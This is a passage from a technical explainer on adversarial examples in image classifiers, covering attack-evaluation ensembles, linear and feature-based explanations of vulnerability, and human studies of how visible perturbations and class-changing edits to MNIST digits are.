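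In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built an evaluation method on this idea. They combined seven minimum-norm attacks, including their own adaptation of a PGD variant, into ensembles that keep the smallest perturbation any member finds for each image. They compared these ensembles with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the public ranking RobustBench uses to score defences at one perturbation budget. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each, but did not test digits.

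Each ensemble uses a fixed total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where each forward or backward pass counts as one query. FGSM uses two queries, and Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack uses 4,000. A simple procedure divides the queries among the attacks, starting with none and repeatedly giving more to whichever attack improves the result most per added query. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the models to choose the division and tested it on the other 13.

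An attack's score is the area it removes from under the accuracy curve, relative to the best perturbations found by the whole pool. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles equalled or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 held-out models under L1, on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L∞. This comparison somewhat favours the ensembles because they were built for whole curves, while AutoAttack's curve was linearly interpolated from tests at ten budgets.

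At a single fixed ε, the setting AutoAttack was designed for, the results were more mixed. On average, the ensembles lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under L2 and 0.6 points more under L1. Under L∞, the distance used in most digit experiments, they lowered it by 0.2 points less and matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models.

There is stronger evidence against ranking models at one budget. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞. Durgule's two clothing models show the same effect on a small scale.

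The new ensembles are unreliable for testing defences that mask their gradients, because all seven of their attacks follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding black-box attacks to the pool. AutoAttack partly avoids the problem because one of its four attacks, the Square attack, doesn't need gradients.

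## Why many small pixel changes add up

In the four-pixel model above, FGSM moved each pixel by 0.1 and the score fell by 0.8. The weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 have an average absolute value of 2, so the fall equals 0.1 × 2 × 4, which is the budget times the average weight times the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this product. For a linear score with n inputs and mean absolute weight m, the best perturbation within an L∞ budget ε shifts the score by

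ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn.

The limit ε on the change to each pixel stays the same as the number of pixels grows, but every extra pixel adds to the shift in the score. With enough pixels, changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in the score.

If random noise moves each pixel up or down by ε, the changes that raise the score mostly cancel those that lower it. With n weights of similar size m, the typical shift is only εm√n. An attacker who also changes each pixel by ε can shift the score 28 times as far for a 784-pixel MNIST digit, and about 388 times as far for a 224×224 colour photograph. This fits the early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that noise stronger than their adversarial perturbations caused no errors.

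### From linear models to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers favour units such as the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because networks made of nearly linear parts are easier to train. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that networks were vulnerable because they were so nonlinear. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. There is a rational number arbitrarily close to every real number, but a random draw from the real numbers almost never hits one.

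The main evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is that FGSM, which treats the loss as linear, works on neural networks. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 89.4% on a maxout network, close to the 99.9% on a softmax classifier, which is linear and has one score per digit. The softmax result is expected from εmn. The maxout result is more informative because a gradient computed at the original digit is not guaranteed to be useful after pixels change by 0.25.

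Goodfellow and colleagues also gradually moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's ten scores. The scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions, which would help explain why they transfer between models. If two models have learned similar weights, a step that raises one model's loss will probably raise the other's. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example made for the maxout network, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The rate of agreement with the maxout network was 54.3% for a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near particular points. FGSM caused a 55.4% error rate in the RBF network, but the network also had lower confidence in its mistakes, averaging 1.2%.

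### What the formula predicts for photographs

Whether the larger number of inputs makes large photographs much easier to attack than digits depends on how the weights change as images grow. The table compares an MNIST digit at ε = 0.25 with a 224×224 colour photograph at ε = 4/255, a budget about sixteen times smaller. The constant c does not depend on image size, and figures can be compared only within a row.

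| Mean absolute weight | Shift | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | Photograph, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, the same for all sizes | εmn | 196m | 2,361m |
| c/√n | εc√n | 7.0c | 6.1c |
| c/n | εc | 0.25c | 0.016c |

If the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows, the attacker can shift the photograph's score twelve times as far as the digit's, despite the smaller budget. If the weights shrink with the square root of the number of inputs, the two shifts are nearly equal. If they shrink in proportion to the number of inputs, the photograph's score shifts much less than the digit's.

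Enlarging an image doesn't necessarily make a linear classifier easier to attack. Suppose every pixel of a digit becomes a 2×2 block of identical pixels. The classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original pixel's weight and produce the same scores as before. An L∞ attacker then has four times as many pixels to change but can't shift the score any further.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that even with fixed weights, the formula omits the score of the unaltered image. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as n grows, that score grows with n too, so the attacker's larger shift has a larger score to overcome. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s to 200×200 pixels, added a little noise, and trained linear classifiers at both sizes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The enlarged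 digits were no easier to attack, even though they had fifty times as many pixels. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the original size and 31 at the larger one, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100×100 image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey and then towards the other colour, and a person would see that change too. So a linear classifier with many inputs doesn't always have adversarial examples. They propose that adversarial examples arise from the angle of the boundary between two classes. Real images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images,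 and a boundary can separate them well but still pass close to them if it tilts along directions in which they hardly vary. Stronger regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, reduced this tilt in their linear classifiers.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought the 3-versus-7 perturbation looked unrelated to the digits, but Tanay and Griffin thought it resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. In their view, the linear classifier's mistakes are less mysterious than those of an ImageNet network, which come from much fainter, noise-like patterns.

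### Gradient size and input dimension

The middle row of the table describes networks as they usually are before training, with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs each unit receives. The typical weight therefore shrinks as 1/√n. This keeps signals at a steady strength from layer to layer, but *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that it also makes networks more vulnerable as images get larger. With random weights, the pixels' contributions to an unaltered image's score partly cancel, so the score's typical size doesn't depend on n. An attacker chooses the sign of every change so that the effects add up instead of cancelling, and the shift in the score grows as √n. Tanay and Griffin's objection doesn't apply here, because the unaltered image's score doesn't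 grow along with the shift.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that in fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and therefore the damage from a small FGSM step, grows as √n, where n is the number of pixels. This holds almost regardless of the number or arrangement of layers. It also holds for L2 attacks if the L2 budget grows with the image so that the change per pixel stays the same.

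The proof has several assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and a path through the network visits each layer at most once.
- The weights have mean zero and the standard starting variance, 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit.
- Weights in different layers are independent, and the weights of any one unit are uncorrelated.
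- All pixels have statistically similar connections to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the image border.

Standard starting weights satisfy the theorem's conditions on means, variances and correlations by design, but the theorem no longer applies once training changes the weights. It also does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

The evidence for trained networks is experimental. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to up to 256×256 pixels by copying pixels, then trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of weights at each size. After ordinary training, the gradients and the vulnerability to PGD still grew in line with √n, while accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. Adversarial training weakened the effect, and training strong enough to remove it also reduced accuracy.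 The attack's budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level in an image file, so the experiment shows little about the large budgets used on digits.

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so a network could in principle do as well on the enlarged images as on the originals. Networks given ordinary training are more vulnerable on the enlarged images, which suggests a fault in the training. On real photographs, extra resolution can help. In tests on a 12-class set made from ImageNet, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the original 256×256 images than on shrunken versions.

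### Dimension or image complexity

Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to every classifier, however it was trained. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used the fact that if a set fills half of a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point of the cube is close to it. A classifier divides the cube of all possible images into regions, one per label. Unless the images of a class are concentrated in a small part of the cube, most of them must be close to a region with another label.

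Let U be the highest density of a class, on a scale where 1 means that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class. Then for a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some point within L2 distance ε is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97% for images of any size, and a distance of 1 is small compared with the 28 between opposite corners of the MNIST cube. But real classes are far from evenly spread. If every pixel in a class stayed within a fixed tenth of the brightness range, U would be at least 10⁷⁸⁴ for images the size of MNIST digits. The bound would then guarantee nothing until ε was about 17, whereas a perturbation of length 14 is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey.

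The formula is the same for L∞ attacks, but only values of ε below 1 make sense, so it guarantees nothing for concentrated classes. Shafahi and colleagues argue that a better proof would not help much, because some sets nearly reach the bound. Their theorem also counts any nearby point that the classifier labels differently as an adversarial example, even if the point's true class has changed. The theorem therefore describes how close together the classifier's regions must be, but does not prove that imperceptible attacks on photographs are unavoidable.

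In their experiments on enlarged digits, they replaced each MNIST pixel with a b×b block of copies and proved that the limits on robustness scale exactly with b. If every possible classifier is vulnerable to L2 perturbations of size ε on the original digits, every classifier on the enlarged ones is vulnerable at bε, and the reverse also holds. The L2 length of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the limits stay the same relative to the image.

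Ordinary training didn't reach this limit, and Shafahi and colleagues found that networks trained on enlarged digits were much easier to fool than networks trained on the originals. After adversarial training, however, each doubling of the digits' width and height, from 28×28 to 56×56 and then to 112×112, roughly doubled the L2 perturbation that the networks withstood, as the theorem predicts. This result also agrees with the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment, in which adversarial training could remove the dependence on image size.

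Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56×56 MNIST with CIFAR-10 to separate the effect of the number of inputs from that of image complexity. Both have ten classes and a similar number of inputs (3,136 and 3,072), but CIFAR-10 networks were still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the images, because neighbouring pixels are less alike in photographs than in digits, which makes the classes more spread out and U lower. They couldn't measure U for either dataset, so the theorem is only a plausible explanation of the gap. The comparison does, however, rule out input dimension as the cause of this gap.

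Szegedy and colleagues' AlexNet examples provide a rough check on full-size photographs. These examples needed about a tenth of the change per pixel that their MNIST examples did. With fixed weights, the linear formula predicts a 192-fold difference for a 224×224 colour image, and the square-root rule predicts a 14-fold difference. The observed difference, roughly tenfold, is much closer to the square-root prediction, but greater image complexity could also have caused some or all of it.

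### How linear the networks are

A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear within each. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses between regions. They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, following the line from a test image to its FGSM version. If the linear explanation were exactly true, the two images would be in the same region, or at least in regions with nearly the same gradient.

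Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the lines crossed many regions, and that FGSM directions usually crossed more of them than random directions did. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and 1.76. The gradient also changed along the way, differing from the gradient at the starting point by more than 250% on average across all the images. In adversarially trained networks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer regions than in ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that these results falsify the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation.

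They have refuted the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function from the image to its adversarial example. The claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear also looks doubtful if robust networks bend less. But FGSM can work without a constant gradient as long as the pixel changes keep raising the loss on balance, and they can do so through hundreds of small bends. An error of 250% could even come from a gradient that keeps its direction and becomes 3.5 times as long, which would make the attack work better than the linear approximation predicts. The published average doesn't separate changes in length from changes in direction.

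The linear approximation works well at small budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different defences and attacked them with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of the defence. Penalising large gradients during training worked about as well as training on PGD examples. The digit budget of 0.25 is fifty times larger, so curvature matters more.

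The arithmetic of the linear explanation still holds, in that many coordinated changes add up while random ones cancel. But it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people ignore.

### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

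A made-up example shows how a feature can be both predictive and easy to attack. Suppose that 784-pixel images come in two classes. Each pixel averages 0.52 in the first class and 0.48 in the second, with independent random variation of standard deviation 0.1. A single pixel identifies the class only 58% of the time. The average of all 784 pixels is almost never wrong, because averaging cancels most of the random variation but preserves the difference between the classes. But an attacker who darkens every pixel of a first-class image by 0.04 gives it the average brightness of the second class. The attack exploits a real regularity that the classifier has learned from the data. The result is an error only if people define the classes by something other than such faint differences, as they do for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a mismatch between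 the human idea of robustness and the geometry of the data.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that look mislabelled. They perturbed each training image, such as a photograph of a dog, until an existing network classified it as a randomly chosen class, such as "cat", and then gave it that label. What a person sees in each picture was therefore unrelated to its label. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the perturbations must have contained information that also helps to classify unperturbed images. In a second experiment, they built a training set meant to contain only robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack. Both experiments used natural images, from CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes, so the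 results are not direct evidence about digits.

Later papers accept that such features exist but dispute what they are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples use no such features. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots that come from one particular set of weights.

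The fragile-features account explains transfer more fully than the linear one does. Two networks trained on similar data learn the same predictive patterns, so a perturbation that imitates a pattern fools both. If the perturbation instead exploited a bug specific to one network's weights, there would be no such reason to expect it to fool the other.

### Features that share neurons

Recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with 20 neurons can represent 20 features as directions at right angles to each other. It can represent more if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Raising the first feature by 1 then lowers the network's reading of each of the other two by 0.5. This does little harm as long as ordinary images rarely activate several features at once. But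 an attacker can slightly activate many features whose side effects all push the same target in the same direction. These side effects add up across features, just as the effects of small pixel changes add up to εmn.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this first on small neural networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons and reconstruct them. The inputs were synthetic numbers, not images. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed in more features and generally became more vulnerable to adversarial examples, with one exception where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

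For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different degrees of adversarial training. They couldn't measure superposition directly in these networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, and took low reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction error. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while FGSM examples activated hardly any more than clean images.

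The ImageNet result shows only that making a network more robust changes the proxy for superposition, not that changing superposition affects robustness. It would also fit the fragile-features account. If adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, it has fewer left to pack, and reconstruction becomes easier even if the packing never caused the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that without a way to alter superposition in real networks, they can't tell how much it contributes to the vulnerability.

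Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to such a test by controlling how many neurons a network had to represent its classes. They used an artificial task in which the true classes were known, and passed the evidence for all the classes through a single layer. With 6 classes in 2 neurons, the perturbations PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with those calculated from how the classes overlapped in the layer. With 90 classes in 30 neurons, the average was 0.92. When every class had its own neuron, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the true class.

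Whether an attack made for one network also fooled another depended on whether the two had arranged their features alike. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network learned its own arrangement, and 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred.

They then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, on four natural-image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), STL-10 and TinyImageNet. A narrow layer before the output forced the classes to share neurons. They compared each successful attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps. The table gives the average correlation between the two.

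| Neurons per class in the narrow layer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The prediction works best when the layer is narrowest, but at that width the CIFAR-10 network classified only 58.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 89.3% when the layer had one neuron per class. In the more accurate network, the overlaps explain little of what the attacks do. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced a similar pattern without a narrow layer. It pushed the network's representations into fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

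Adversarial examples don't require superposition. The linear classifier for 3s and 7s has no hidden neurons in which features could overlap, yet FGSM makes it misclassify nearly every digit. Superposition may matter more on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 has to compute 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers. A digit network has only ten classes to distinguish, and neither group tested a digit network.

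## How visible the changes are to people

The definition of an adversarial example relies on the assumption that no change within the budget alters an image's true class. In experiments with human viewers, this assumption failed for many digits at budgets that researchers commonly use.

### The customary budgets

Most L∞ evaluations use the following budgets.

| Collection | ε | In brightness levels (of 255) | L2 length if every value changes by ε |
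|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 8 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 4/255 (0.016) | 4 | 6.1 |

The MNIST budget is about ten times the CIFAR-10 budget and nineteen times the ImageNet one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that digits allow large changes because their pixels are nearly binary. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, ink stays at 1 − ε or above and blank background at ε or below, so the smallest possible gap between them is 1 − 2ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, which leaves a gap of 0.5, and reported that people read such digits without difficulty. A budget of 0.3 leaves a gap of 0.4. Photographs have no such gap, because much of what identifies an object lies in small differences between middle tones, and changes of 0.3 would obscure them.

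At ε = 0.5 the budget becomes meaningless, because an attacker can change every pixel to the same grey and make all the images identical. A classifier has to give that grey square a single label, which is right for only one class, or about a tenth of MNIST. Neither a classifier nor a person can have a higher robust accuracy than that at this budget.

### Stated and measured visibility

The network in Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial loses most of its accuracy at ε values above 0.15, where people can see the changes to the images. Inkawhich writes that the changes become evident at ε = 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, although people can still identify the digits. Inkawhich calls adversarial perturbations imperceptible at the start of the tutorial, as is common in introductions to the subject.

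The word "imperceptible" suits photographs better. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon" with a perturbation they call "imperceptibly small". They say its size corresponds to one brightness level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The MNIST budget is 76 times as large.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured when people start to notice a change. They used three 299×299-pixel ImageNet photographs (a panda, a macaw and a cat). Participants saw the original, strengthened a perturbation step by step with the arrow keys, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different. They could also step back to the original. The results come from the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

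Eight of the ten perturbations moved every colour value in a chosen set towards mid-grey by the same amount. The other two followed the directions of FGSM and PGD attacks on an ImageNet network. The table gives some of the median thresholds. The FGSM figure is the median total change divided by the number of values.

| Photograph | What changes | Values changed | Just noticeable change (levels of 255) |
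|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | red in scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | red around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | all colours in an 8×12 patch | 288 | 35 |
| Cat | all colours in a 101×101 patch | 30,603 | 12 |
| Panda | all colours in a 101×101 patch | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | the whole picture, towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | the whole picture, FGSM pattern | 268,203 | about 4 |

The typical participant noticed the FGSM pattern on the panda at about four levels, the usual ImageNet budget. On the macaw, the median threshold for noticing the PGD pattern was a root-mean-square change of about two levels. Someone who can switch between the original and the adversarial image may therefore notice an attack that uses the full ImageNet budget. The threshold is probably higher for most viewers, who have no original for comparison.

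### Why equal distances look different

The distance measures don't depend on where the changed pixels are. Brightening 20 black background pixels around an MNIST 3 by 0.3 gives an L∞ distance of 0.3, an L0 distance of 20 and an L2 distance of 0.3 × √20 ≈ 1.34. The 20 pixels look like dust if they are scattered, but if they form two short strokes that close the gaps on the left side of the 3, the picture starts to look like an 8.

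In a photograph, the visibility of a change also depends on the pixels around it. Suppose an attacker moves all the colour values in a 10×10 patch up or down by 8/255 in an irregular pattern. The patch looks grainy in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels differ by a level or two, but is hard to see in grass, where they already differ by dozens of levels. In both places, the L∞ distance is 0.031, the L2 distance is 0.54 and the L0 distance is 300 (counting colour values). The blank background of a digit is like the sky, so an attack on a digit has less texture to hide its changes than an attack on a photograph, even though it is allowed larger changes.

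The results of Sen and colleagues rule out every pixel norm as an exact measure of visibility, including less common ones such as L3. The red changes to the cat's eyes and to scattered pixels affect 288 values each, so at equal strength they have the same length under any norm. Yet people noticed the change around the eyes at a strength of 37 levels and the scattered one only at 62. One clear mismatch like this is enough to refute a claim that a norm fits human perception in general. On the panda, people even noticed a change to the central patch at a lower strength than the same change to the whole picture, perhaps because the patch has a visible edge. L3 came closest to a constant threshold, but it still varied considerably, and three photographs are too few to recommend it.

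Two other studies support this with different methods. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five images closest to an original from up to 20 altered versions. Their choices agreed well with each other but differed from a ranking by L1 distance. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected human ratings of how faithful adversarial images are to their originals, so that others could test replacements for the usual distance measures.

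Pixel distances can overstate or understate how visible a change is. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives examples of CIFAR-10 pictures that have been slightly shifted or rotated. The pictures look almost the same, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values have changed, and the L2 distance is at least 15.8, about nine times the largest L2 distance the customary L∞ budget allows.

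Sharif and colleagues tested for the opposite error by asking 201 people to label digits. One group saw 75 unaltered MNIST images. Another saw the same images after an automatic L0 attack, which succeeded on 68 of them and changed 4.9% of their pixels on average. A third group saw digits that a team member had edited by hand to mislead both people and a robust network, changing 4.5% of the pixels, or about 35 of 784. People correctly labelled 95% of the unaltered digits, 97% of the automatically altered ones and 3% of the hand-edited ones. They were nearly as confident about the hand-edited digits as about the others. Similar tests with L2 and L∞ on CIFAR-10 photographs also produced large differences in human accuracy at equal distances.

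More elaborate measures have problems too. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of two images and gives 1 for identical ones. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 for pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 for one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. Sen and colleagues tried measuring the distance between two images in a network's last hidden layer. On the macaw, a just noticeable PGD change had a median distance of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for a just noticeable change to scattered red values. This is unsurprising, because PGD searches for changes that have a large effect on the network.

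Network-based distances can still be useful. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a study of seven types of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of an ordinary AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgements of these attacks. That makes it a good way to compare how visible different attacks are, though the study may not represent every perturbation an attacker could try.

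### Digits that change class within the budget

Sharif and colleagues edited digits by hand, changing the true class while keeping the pixel distance small. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used this idea to attack robust models in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

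In an invariance adversarial example, the reverse of an ordinary one, the attacker changes the image within the budget until people see a different class, but the model keeps its old answer. A model that gives the same answer for every image within the budget resists all ordinary attacks, but it misclassifies any of those images that belong to another class.

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that first thresholds every pixel at 0.5. Because ink and background differ so much in brightness, the threshold recovers the original digit despite nearly all L∞ changes smaller than 0.5 to pixels that were close to black or white. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below the threshold. People don't threshold digits when they read them, so they see the grey strokes clearly on the black background, while the classifier removes the strokes and still labels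 the image a 1.

The automatic attack does not use any model. Its L0 version works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, for example an 8, and collect the training images of all other classes, leaving out the least typical fifth.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These operations are meant to leave its class unchanged.
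3. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5 and group them into connected-looking regions with a clustering algorithm.
5. Apply every combination of these regions to the 8, and use a generative model of digits to choose a result that looks like a plausible digit of the new class.

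The last two steps remove changes that aren't needed to make the 8 look like a 3, which halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful examples had an average of 25.9 changed pixels. The simpler L∞ version picks a target class that suits the digit, such as 7 or 4 for a 1, finds a close image of that class in the same way, and moves each pixel's value towards that image by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit on changes.

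Tramèr and colleagues had 40 people label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered and half produced by the attacks. Their stated rule was that an attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. All the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Attack | Digits that people assigned to a new class |
|---|---|
| L0, automatic | 55% |
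| L∞, ε = 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automatic figures may be somewhat too high for the 70% rule. Jacobsen and colleagues report 55% for the L0 attack and 21% for the L∞ attack in their table, but 48 and 14 of 100 images in their text. Tramèr and colleagues list 55 L0 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without consensus. These add up to 107, but would add up to 100 if the 55 were 48. The larger numbers probably include every image for which the most common answer was a new digit, since both groups used that looser rule to select images for testing the models.

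They then tested six models on the images that people now saw as a different class. The table shows how often each model gave the new label. An asterisk marks attacks outside the distance or budget that the defence was designed for.

| Model | L0 | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training, L∞, ε = 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD training, L2, ε = 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |
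| ABS, which models how each digit looks | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS, the same with thresholding | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Sparse Fourier defence against L0 attacks | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |

All the models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On the altered ones, every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Binary-ABS, for example, has a robust accuracy of 60% at ε = 0.4 by the usual measure, but it matched people's labels on only 8% of the successful invariance examples.

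The comparison with the undefended network is less reliable than it appears in the table. At ε = 0.3 it is based on 21 images, so 33% is seven images and 14% is three. It also depends on the choice of network. Jacobsen and colleagues' undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images. It therefore did slightly worse than two of the defended models on L0 and no better than any of them on L∞.

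A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to train several networks of the same design, with budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the invariance examples, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended network.

The attack also succeeds against a network by Zhang and colleagues that has a mathematically certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that ε, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would also agree with people 63% and 12% of the time, because people changed their label on 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but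 it guarantees the original label even when the changes to the image have made that label wrong.

This affects how to interpret high robust accuracy on MNIST. Suppose a classifier always gave the label that people give. At ε = 0.3, the handmade examples would change its answer on 26% of the test digits, and the usual score would count each of these as an error. Its robust accuracy could be at most about 74%, if 50 digits are a fair sample. Mądry and colleagues' robust network kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack. If that is close to its true robustness, part of its score comes from giving the original label to images that people would label differently. At ε = 0.4, a classifier that matched people could score at most about 12%.

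Networks can learn such rigid answers because MNIST's images are centred, straightened and nearly binary, and don't include the in-between digits that the attack creates. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a network using the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a shortcut. This count should be a poor guide to whether an image is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts this fairly well, and it can remain predictive after L∞ changes of 0.4. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data made networks agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still agreed less often than an undefended network.

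A better distance measure would solve the problem only if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly. With such a measure, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any new image, because the nearest example would always have the right label.

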